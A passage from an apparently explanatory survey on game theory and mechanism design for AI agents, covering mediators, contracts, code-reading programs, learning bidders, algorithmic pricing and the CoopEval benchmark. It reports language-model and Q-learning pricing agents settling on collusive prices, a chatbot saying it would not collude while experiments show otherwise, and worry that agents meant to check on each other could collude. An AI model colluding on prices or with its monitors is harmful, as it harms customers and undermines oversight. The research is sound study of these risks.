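Recommendations don't help in the bargaining example, though. They work only if following them is in each player's interest, and company 2 prefers to use the tool whatever company 1 does. Only a ban or a payment can change that.

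The outside party can also influence deployers by controlling what they know, even when its aims differ from theirs. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, a platform knows how creative its users want answers to be, and several deployers want to match that preference but don't know it. If the platform told them, they would all choose the same setting. A platform that wants some variety can instead give each deployer a hint with a different random error, arranged so that the average setting still follows the users' preference. The deployers follow the hints because they have no better information, though they would rather know the exact preference.

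### Mediators and contracts

Madmon and Tennenholtz call all of these measures mediation. In game theory, the term usually has a narrower meaning: a third party acts for any players who delegate to it, following a plan known in advance. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) formally defines a mediator as having a joint strategy for every group of players that might delegate to it. Players may act for themselves instead, but those who delegate can't then choose a different action.

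Suppose companies A and B, in the database dilemma without the fine, can use a mediator. If both delegate, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that one. A's payoffs are:

| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **A cooperates** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is dominant, and if both companies delegate, each gets 2. The mediator needs no money and forces nobody to take part. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a company whose rival defects gets 1 whether it delegates or defects.

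The mediator's plan for a company that delegates alone is crucial, because if the mediator cooperated on that company's behalf, the other company could defect and take 3. In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents vote on which mediator to use. Their instructions include a warning that canceling the trade when only one party delegates prevents exploitation but may discourage use of the mediator. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models also propose mediators and vote on them.

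A contract commits the players to actions or payments and takes effect only if all of them accept it. A and B could agree that a company that defects pays the other 1.5. If B cooperates, A then gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore dominant once both have signed, and both have reason to sign because each gets 2 instead of 1. Any payment above 1 would be enough, the same threshold as for the database operator's fine. Unlike the fine, the payment goes to the injured party and binds only companies that have agreed to it, but someone still has to enforce it.

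A contract that benefits everyone who signs it may harm others. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that commit to matching their competitors' prices. These commitments can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, which harms their customers.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents may be able to make conditional commitments without a mediator or a contract. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who submit programs that can read one another's text before acting. Suppose A and B both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each company gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single encounter with no fine. *Similarity-based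 cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this copy-checking program to work from 1984.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that players can reach any combination of payoffs that their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma, that amount is 1. The deal can be unequal. For example, both companies could submit a program that defects against any program other than itself. Against a copy of itself, it always cooperates when it plays for B and cooperates with probability 3/4 when it plays for A. A would then get 2.25 and B 1.5, and B would have no reason to deviate because deviating would get it at most 1. The companies still have to agree on which program to submit, and their interests differ.

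Checking for identical text is also fragile. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, even a changed comment would cause two otherwise identical programs to defect. Researchers have designed other programs that base their choice on how the opponent will behave. Those in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) use formal logic to cooperate with programs that differ from them, but never with one that defects.

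A simple version cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic by Martin Löb implies that two such programs will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies programs that run their opponent's code instead. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave the same, but they need a way to avoid an endless chain in which each simulates the other simulating it.

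Deployers rarely let rivals read their agents' code or model weights. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied what happens when programs get only partial information about each other. If each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the equilibria without randomisation lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Testing an agent before dealing with it doesn't solve this problem if the agent can tell the test from the real encounter.

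Cooperation through code therefore depends on a rule about disclosure, and on some assurance that deployers run the code they disclose. More disclosure is not always better for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency increased cooperation in their experiments, but they worry that AI agents meant to check on one another could use that transparency to collude.

### Misleading one's own agent

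After choosing an agent, a deployer still has to tell it what to pursue. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, showed that users may do better by giving their own agents false information. In their model, users enter figures such as production costs into no-regret learners, which then play a game repeatedly on their behalf, so choosing what to enter is itself a game between the users.

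One of their examples has two firms that each decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. A firm that reports a lower cost to its agent makes the agent produce more:

| Costs reported to the agents | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both honest (1/2)** | 1/36 | 1/36 | 2/3 |
| **Only firm 1 reports 3/8** | 1/32 | 1/64 | 5/8 |
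| **Both report 2/5** | 1/50 | 1/50 | 3/5 |

Firm 1's agent produces more than is best for firm 1 at firm 2's current output, but firm 2's agent learns to cut back, which more than makes up for the loss. The firms are in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by misreporting alone, but in the users' equilibrium both report 2/5 and earn less than if both were honest. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

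Misreporting can also help both users. A no-regret learner will not give up a dominant strategy to teach its opponent a better response, but its user can make it do so by overstating the value of another move. In one game, a player with a dominant strategy gets 2 if both users are honest. If both misreport, the payoffs can come close to 3 and 4, which is better for both. In games similar to matching pennies, each user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest, but in the users' equilibrium both get the same payoffs as if they had been honest.

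These results apply to users who understand how the learners will respond, and the proofs concern long-run averages. They still pose a problem for mechanism designers, because an agent may faithfully report a type that its user has misstated. Users may have reason to misstate their types to their agents even in second-price auctions.

### What an outside party must know

Bans and payments work only if the outside party can observe the deployers' choices. A platform that supplies the price tool can see who uses it, but it may not know which model or prompt is behind an agent. A payer also needs to know the payoffs. If the tool were worth 0.10 to company 2 instead of 0.05, a promise of 0.05 would not be enough, and if the payer asked company 2 what the tool was worth, company 2 would have reason to exaggerate. This is the usual mechanism design problem of private types, except that the participants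 are deployers.

Deployers may not know the payoffs either. Mammadli and colleagues found that more runs kept revealing differences between models until each match-up had been run about 150 times. The best model also depended on the game. Llama 3.3 70B earned the most when two firms competed on quantity, while the smallest Granite model did best in the game of chicken and in second-price auctions.

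A deployer often doesn't know which model its rival uses. Mammadli and colleagues tested methods that learn which model to deploy from the results of earlier rounds. In the quantity game, the best method scored 47.7 out of 100 on a measure that combines winnings with low running costs. Choosing in hindsight, with knowledge of the rival's model, would have scored 80.7. Deployers with so little information may not reach the equilibrium of the agent design game, so the equilibrium predicts their choices less reliably.

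Madmon and Tennenholtz also consider the objection that markets may correct themselves, so that intervention does more harm than good. They reply that researchers should find out when intervention is needed, and suggest that it could be required to leave no participant worse off. The payment of 0.05 meets that requirement, but the tool ban does not.

### Does the regress stop?

There may be another level above the design stage, because deployers choose among models from a few companies, and those companies could also respond to one another. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game among providers that each advise many clients and want their own clients to do well. If each provider advises clients in only one role, such as buyers but not sellers, a single round of the providers' game has the same equilibria as the original game.

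It makes a difference when a provider advises both sides. Suppose clients meet in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player −2 and mutual defection gives each −4, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −5. One provider advises 90% of clients and another advises 10%. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small provider's average −0.4, so the large provider's clients have a reason to switch. Shaki and colleagues leave switching out of their model and assume that clients always follow advice. Their work describes a possible future rather than providers' current behavior.

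Strategic choices continue after an agent is chosen. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, users decide what preferences to report to their own agents. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that agents will also make strategic choices about themselves, by adopting new preferences that serve their present ones better.

At every level, one can either choose the best move under the existing rules or change the rules, so the distinction between agent design and mechanism design recurs in the agent design game. An analysis of a particular decision can usually treat choices that change slowly as fixed. A deployer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but a provider may need months to train a new model, so the deployer can reasonably take the available models as given when writing a prompt.

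The outside party may be a player too. A platform that earns a fee each time an agent uses the price tool has little reason to ban the tool.

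## Do learning agents behave as the rules assume?

Mechanism designers usually predict that agents will play an equilibrium, but a learning agent doesn't calculate one. It follows an update rule, repeating actions that have earned high rewards and dropping those that haven't. If such agents still reach the predicted equilibrium, mechanism design theory applies unchanged, but if they don't, the designer also has to know how they learn.

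### Regret and where it leads

Regret compares what an agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the others. If player $i$ chose $a_i^t$ in round $t$ and the others chose $a_{-i}^t$, its regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_i^T = \max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\Big]$$

For a no-regret learner, $R_i^T/T$ tends to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the others do. A standard example is the multiplicative-weights algorithm, which gives every action a weight and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it raises the weights of the actions that would have given high payoffs.

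Now suppose that all the players are no-regret learners, and let $p(a)$ be the share of rounds in which they played the combination $a$. A player's average regret is the most it could have gained, against this record, by using one fixed action throughout. As everyone's average regret vanishes, the record approaches a distribution in which

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a'_i, a_{-i}) \quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every action } a'_i$$

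Game theorists call such a distribution a coarse correlated equilibrium. Only the long-run record has to satisfy the condition, so the agents' choices may keep cycling. Coarse correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and many other distributions.

The difference can cost a seller a lot of money. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives the example of a first-price auction with two bidders who both value the item at 1. They always bid the same amount as each other, and a coin toss decides who wins. Their shared bid is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, each in a quarter of the rounds. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per round. The best a bidder could have done with the same bid in every round is about 0.27, by bidding just above 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, so neither bidder has any regret. The seller gets an average of 0.46, although the Nash equilibrium price is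 close to 1. A bidder who knew that both were about to bid 0 could win by bidding a cent more, but regret only measures the gain from switching to one fixed bid for all rounds.

For every coarse correlated equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms converge to it, so a designer who knows only that the agents have no regret can't tell which one to expect. One cautious response is to judge rules by the worst outcome the agents might reach, a criterion that *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* calls guaranteed efficiency. Another response is to study particular algorithms.

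### Auctions between learning bidders

Kolumbus and Nisan did this for advertisers who each enter a value into a bidding agent, which then bids for them in a long series of auctions. In their model, the values stay fixed, bids are multiples of a small unit, and no agent bids more than the value it was given.

Two multiplicative-weights agents in a second-price auction provably don't learn to bid truthfully, although truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Suppose the first agent values the item at 1 and the second values it at 0.5. The first agent soon learns to bid above 0.5, because lower bids sometimes lose. All its bids above 0.5 earn the same, so it spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1. From then on the second agent loses every auction whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding at random between 0 and 0.5. The agent with the higher value wins, but in simulations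 it paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would pay if both bid truthfully.

This gives users a reason to lie to their own agents. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports it honestly always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5. If the user reports 1 instead, their agent always wins, pays about 0.27 and earns them about 0.13 per auction.

In a first-price auction, users' incentive to misreport their values to their agents disappears. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is well below the best one. Multiplicative weights and most other standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. If the play of two such agents converges, the one with the higher value wins and pays about the other's value. For users, a first-price auction between these agents therefore works like a textbook second-price auction, where reporting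 truthfully is best, even though a second-price auction between the same agents does not.

However, first-price rules are not always safe. Kolumbus and Nisan also simulated first-price auctions of two advertising slots, one with half the clicks of the other, between users who valued a click equally. When both users misreported strategically, they kept 89% of the total value and the auctioneer received 11%, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium.

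A different learning algorithm can reverse the ranking of the two formats. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, in which two Q-learners both valued an item at 1 and could bid in steps of 0.05 up to 0.95.

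| Learners | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiplicative weights, values 1 and 0.5** | price near 0.5, as in equilibrium | average price 0.27, below equilibrium |
| **Q-learning, both values 1** | average bid 0.24, far below equilibrium | bids near 0.95, as in equilibrium |

Banchio and Skrzypacz traced the low bids in first-price auctions to what happens after one agent outbids the other. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so it learns to win by as little as possible, which helps the pair return to low bids. The winner of a second-price auction gains nothing by lowering its bid.

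When Banchio and Skrzypacz told both agents the lowest bid that would have won, the agents could update their estimates for every possible bid, and their bids in first-price auctions rose to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions to first-price rules. Multiplicative weights also learns from what every bid would have earned, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the first-price results. The second-price results may differ because a Q-learner with a value of 1 always had a profitable higher bid to discover, while the weaker bidder in Kolumbus and Nisan's example had no such bid.

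Both results come from auctions with two bidders and fixed values. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the Q-learning result depends on specific implementations in which both bidders use the same algorithm. So neither format is the right choice for learning agents in general.

### Exploiting a learning buyer

A seller who knows that a buyer is learning can also exploit this. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer for $T$ rounds. The buyer's value for the item changes from round to round, and the buyer learns separately what to do at each value. Suppose the value is 1/4 half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, and no other fixed price earns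 more.

The seller can do better by giving the item away during the first half of the game and charging 1 during the second half. The buyer has two options, to take the item at the going price or to stay out, and it follows whichever has the better total so far:

| Buyer's value | First half (price 0) | Second half (price 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | buys, gaining 1 each time | buys, gaining 0 |
| **1/2** | buys, gaining 1/2 each time | buys at a loss of 1/2 until the end, when its total reaches 0 |
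| **1/4** | buys, gaining 1/4 each time | buys at a loss of 3/4 until round 2*T*/3, when its total reaches 0 |

Between rounds $T/2$ and $2T/3$ the buyer always pays 1, which brings the seller $T/6$. The buyer also pays 1 in half of the last $T/3$ rounds, which brings another $T/6$, so the seller's revenue is $T/3$ instead of $T/4$. With more options, timed so that the buyer always has one that looks good in hindsight, the seller can get almost $T/2$, the items' whole value to the buyer. This works against any mean-based learner, and *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends it to auctions with several buyers.

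The buyer's no-regret guarantee holds throughout. When the item is worth 1/2 to the buyer, it ends with a total payoff of 0, the same as if it had never bought. A sensible person would stop paying 1 for something worth 1/2, but the algorithm has no information that the high prices will last.

Braverman and colleagues also found a defence that the agent designer can apply. The buyer with a value of 1/2 would have done better by behaving as it does when its value is 1/4, because it would then have stopped buying at round $2T/3$. They built a no-regret algorithm that also has no regret relative to behaving as if its value were lower. Against this algorithm, the seller can't earn noticeably more than with the best fixed price. The proof resembles the theory of truthful mechanisms, because a buyer that wouldn't have gained by acting as if its value were lower has no incentive to report a lower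 value.

A milder defence is never to bid above one's value. In the example, the seller can still get $7T/24$ from such a buyer by setting a minimum bid that falls over time. These results assume that the seller can change the rules every round and that the buyer's algorithm does not look ahead. Under fixed rules, the seller could neither give items away nor overcharge later.

### Learning to charge high prices

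Pricing is the best-studied case of learning agents that do well at others' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learners set prices for competing products. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, an agent updated its estimate by

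$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\pi + \delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the speed of learning and $\delta$, set to 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The agents started by choosing prices at random and experimented less and less. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain $\Delta = (\bar\pi - \pi^N)/(\pi^M - \pi^N)$, where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. The average gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings. If one agent cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Agents without memory could not punish price cuts and gained little. The gain also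 fell to 16% when the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.35.

In the experiment examined most closely, about half of the sessions ended with each agent playing a best response to the other. This is an equilibrium of the repeated game, so it doesn't contradict game theory. But a designer who analysed only a single round would have predicted the wrong equilibrium.

Critics doubt that the result matters for real markets. At the midpoint of the settings tested, the agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel write in *Artificial Collusion* that the experiments also commit competitors to the same algorithm, with the same settings, from the same moment, even though other pricing rules outperform it. They argue that firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to match each other so closely.

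Later simulations partly support them. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) finds that collusion depends heavily on both agents having the same settings. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learners without memory hardly colluded when they rarely changed prices at the same time. But *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that differences in pricing technology can increase collusion, so differences between agents don't guarantee competition.

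Researchers also disagree about why the prices are high. One explanation is that the agents explore too little and discard competitive strategies too early, which *An Economy of AI Agents* describes as a learning trap. If so, a firm could profit by switching to a better algorithm and undercutting its rival, and the high prices might not last. Another explanation is that the agents keep prices high by retaliating against price cuts, in which case a better algorithm wouldn't help. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) identifies three kinds of policy behind the high prices, including "naive collusion" and grim-trigger policies, which punish a price cut permanently.

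Exploration also delays collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that an agent can't learn to collude with a rival that is still pricing at random, because that rival doesn't punish price cuts. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that agents that never stop learning keep moving between patterns of play, and that the stability of the equilibria predicts how often prices are high.

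Pricing algorithms can reach high prices without threats. Some economists had proposed no-swap-regret algorithms as a competitive standard for pricing. A seller using one would have earned essentially no more by consistently replacing any one of its prices with another, and two such algorithms competing with each other reach competitive prices. But Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, showed that if the first seller in a market uses one, the next seller has a strong incentive to choose an algorithm that leads both to high prices. The second seller's best response can be to draw prices from a fixed distribution, and the first seller's algorithm is then a best response too. Neither algorithm punishes the other, so a regulator looking for retaliation would find none.

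### Pricing by language models

The objection about speed does not apply to language models, because they need no training in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into the kind of market Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent had a plain instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 periods and its own notes. It was not told the demand for its product or that its competitor was a program. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the one-shot equilibrium.

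Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while another mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to high prices over 21 runs each, but prices were higher under the first, with profits close to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was part of the cause. They rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set its next price again. The agent chose a higher price than it had the first time. Prices also responded to a competitor's cuts and increases for several periods, as they would under a system of rewards and punishments. The main findings held when the researchers repeated the work with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

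A deployer may not notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't.

Real competitors usually differ more than two copies of GPT-4. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers one feature at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
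|---|---|
| **Two patient agents** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
| **One with less data on past prices** | 7% |
| **One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning** | 8% |
| **A larger and a smaller version of the model** | 21% |
| **Three patient agents** | 36% |
| **Four patient agents** | 11% |
| **Five patient agents** | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents differed in patience or data, as the repeated-game model predicted, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

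In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four developers in markets with four sellers. Each was its developer's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than one would expect from their members' single-model results, and markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected.

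In mixed markets, the seller that raised prices gained less than the sellers that followed. Gemini opened at the highest price, and its rivals priced a few cents below it and sold more. A deployer might therefore replace a price leader with a model that follows, although the high prices depend on a seller leading.

These agents don't satisfy the assumptions of the theorems about learning. Their parameters stayed fixed, and they learned only from the record and notes in their prompts, so nothing guarantees that they have low regret. The experiments are better evidence about deployed products than the Q-learning simulations, because firms can buy these models. But demand in the markets was stable and no new firms entered. Keppo and colleagues' four-seller result also differs widely from Lee's results for Claude and Gemini, so a rule designer can't assume that language models in general will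 collude, or that they won't.

### Rules made for learners

A mechanism designer can respond by treating how agents learn as part of the design problem. Google's disclosure of the winning bid is a simple example, since changing what agents observe may change what they learn.

Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outside party can also steer no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium by paying them. They proved that no fixed total budget is always enough, because a no-regret learner can ignore any fixed sum when the number of rounds is large. But the budget can grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average payment per round approaches zero.

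In the example of the two companies that have to agree on a message format, each gets −2 if their formats differ. If the formats match, each gets 5 for its preferred format or 3 for the other. Suppose their agents have settled on structured messages, which company 2 prefers, and an outside party again promises that company 1 will get 6 whenever it uses language and company 2 doesn't.

Each round in which company 1's agent uses structured messages now adds at least 1 to its regret, because it would have earned at least 1 more by using language. If each agent's regret after a million rounds is at most 1,000, company 1's agent has used structured messages in at most 1,000 of them.

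Company 2's agent loses 5 by using structured messages when company 1 uses language, and gains 7 by using them when company 1 does too. If $n$ is the number of rounds in which it used them while company 1 used language, its regret is at least $5n - 7 \times 1{,}000$. Since its regret is at most 1,000, $n$ is at most 1,600. The outside party therefore pays at most 9,600 in total, or less than 0.01 per round. It would have paid nothing if the companies could reason about its promise, because they would have switched at once, but learners have to experience the mismatches first.

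This calculation works for any algorithm that keeps its regret low, so the outside party doesn't need to know which one each company uses. It must still know the payoffs and observe the choices. Zhang and colleagues found that steering is harder in games with several moves, where an observer may see only what the agents did, not what they would have done in other situations. In that case, a cap on the payment per round can make steering impossible.

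Players can use the same technique against the designer. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that in a second-price auction, the bidder with the highest value can offer payments that lead the other learning agents to bid zero, so it wins the item and pays the seller nothing. A designer who relies on steering may therefore have to prevent payments between the agents.

A more ambitious approach is to learn the rules and the agents' behaviour together. The designer looks for the rules $\phi$ that maximise $W(\pi(\phi))$, where $\pi(\phi)$ is how the agents learn to behave under those rules, and finds $\pi(\phi)$ by training agents instead of solving for an equilibrium. The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, applied this to income tax. Simulated workers learned to gather materials, trade and build houses, while a planner learned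 which tax rates gave the best combination of equality and productivity. Its taxes scored 16% higher than those from a leading economic formula. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes, so the planner had to find rates that worked despite this.

In the LLM Economist (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues replaced both the planner and the workers with language models. One model proposed tax rates, and up to a hundred others played workers with incomes and backgrounds based on US census data. The planner's tax rates again improved on the standard formula.

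The auction results are a reason to be cautious about rules found this way, because changing the algorithm was enough to reverse which format earned the seller more. A designer can train rules against many kinds of learner, but deployers may still use an agent unlike any of them.

### Evidence from real markets

Field data can show whether these effects occur outside simulations, but researchers rarely know which algorithms they are observing. Braverman and colleagues cite a study that found advertisers' bids on Microsoft's search engine Bing to be largely consistent with no-regret learning. The data didn't show how much a click was worth to each advertiser, so the study tested only whether some value would make the bids free of regret. Advertisers who used another method might have passed the same test.

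The best-known evidence on prices comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This fits the simulations of collusion, but we can't tell from it whether the programs punished price cuts, failed to explore, or followed rules their vendors had written. Firms have since begun to use language models for pricing, and Fish and colleagues list Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have adopted generative AI tools.

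The operator of a working platform could learn more by randomly assigning comparable auctions to first-price or second-price rules, with and without disclosure of the winning bid, and running them long enough for deployers to adjust or replace their agents. If revenue matched the equilibrium predictions under all four sets of rules, the designer could ignore how the agents learn. The designer would have to account for learning if the ranking of the formats depended on which bidding software the advertisers used.

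The decisive test for pricing would be to replace one seller's agent with a program that looks for the most profitable response to the other agents. If the program earned more over a long period by undercutting them, the high prices came from poor learning, and competition between deployers might lower them. If the other agents' reactions made undercutting unprofitable, better agents would gain nothing by lowering their prices, and only a change in the rules would help customers.

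## Experiments that vary the model and the rules

A deployer that wants a better result can switch to a better model, and a platform can change its rules. An experiment can compare these changes only if it varies both, or varies one while holding the other fixed. It also matters whose result the experiment measures, because a model that bargains a price down raises its deployer's payoff but may not raise social welfare.

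### Six models under six sets of rules

CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, varies both the model and the rules. Earlier experiments each tested a single mechanism in one or two dilemmas. CoopEval tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the database example, the traveller's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points.

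In the repetition condition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds. In the reputation condition, each agent met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record. A second version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. In the mediation and contract conditions, each agent wrote a proposal for a mediator or a contract, all of them voted, and the winning proposal was open to everyone. None of these rules forces an agent to cooperate or brings in outside money.

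The researchers rescaled payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates:

| Rules | Average of all models | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 0.23 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.09 | Qwen, 0.32 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.32 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.20 | Qwen, 0.40 |
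| **Repetition** | 0.59 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | Gemini without reasoning, 0.65 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | Gemini with reasoning, 0.87 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | Gemini without reasoning, 1.14 |

Changing the rules moved the average score by 0.73, much more than changing the model did. GPT-4o's average score over all six sets of rules was 0.28, and the other five models' averages were between 0.45 and 0.51.

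However, the average across all models measures the group's welfare, while a single model's score measures only what that model earned, some of which may have come out of the other players' payoffs. That is how Gemini could score 1.14 under contracts, which is more than universal cooperation gives anyone. Claude scored only 0.56 under the same rules, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected. A deployer can use these scores to pick a model for these games, but a platform would need to know which model makes the group better off, which the scores don't measure.

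### Why equal guarantees gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these mechanisms can sustain cooperation. Their theorem applies to games that have a Nash equilibrium, such as everyone defecting, and another outcome that every player prefers, such as everyone cooperating. Under mediation or contracts, the players can get the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response from every point in the game onwards, so no player relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out. The same holds for repetition and for reputation with the longer records, if another round is likely enough. For reputation with only the partner's record, they prove a weaker version with an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

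The proof relies on a threat to go back to the old equilibrium. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. If the probability of another round is $\delta$, a player who keeps cooperating expects

$$2 + 2\delta + 2\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{2}{1-\delta}$$

A player who defects gets 3 points once and 1 in every later round, which comes to $3 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperating is at least as good when $\delta \ge 1/2$. At the experiment's value of 0.8, cooperating yields 10 points and defecting yields 7, so the incentive to cooperate is strong.

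But the theorem guarantees only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so they implement cooperation only partially, and the agents have to find the good equilibrium themselves. A well-written contract makes this easier than repetition does, because an agent only has to compare two payoffs instead of guessing whether its partner will return a favour. The contracts the models proposed made cooperation a dominant strategy in 94% of public goods games and 81% of prisoner's dilemmas.

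Writing good terms requires some skill, but the agents needed only one good proposal to vote for. They also had to use the mechanism they chose, and GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as its dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Both models accepted contracts more reliably, which explains much of the difference between contracts and mediation.

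Reputation has a weakness that the theorem doesn't show. An agent that defects to punish a cheat looks like a cheat itself to anyone who sees only that it defected. Longer records should help because they show whom the agent was punishing. But the models cooperated slightly less when they had longer records, though the gap between the two averages is smaller than the uncertainty in either. The models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, so an agent in this population had little reason to build a good reputation.

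A higher chance of another round should also favour cooperation, because it makes a good record more valuable. In additional tests on the prisoner's dilemma, a higher chance was associated with less cooperation under reputation and made little difference under repetition. A designer who relied on the theorem would have had no reason to prefer contracts to reputation, or would have tried to improve a reputation system by lengthening the interaction.

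### What happens when deployers switch models

Deployers won't keep using a model that earns little. Tewolde and colleagues simulate their choices with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which successful strategies spread. Let $x_k$ be model $k$'s share of the population, $f_k(x)$ its average payoff against that population, and $\bar f(x)$ the average payoff of all models. In the standard form, the share changes at the rate

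$$\dot x_k = x_k\,\big[f_k(x) - \bar f(x)\big]$$

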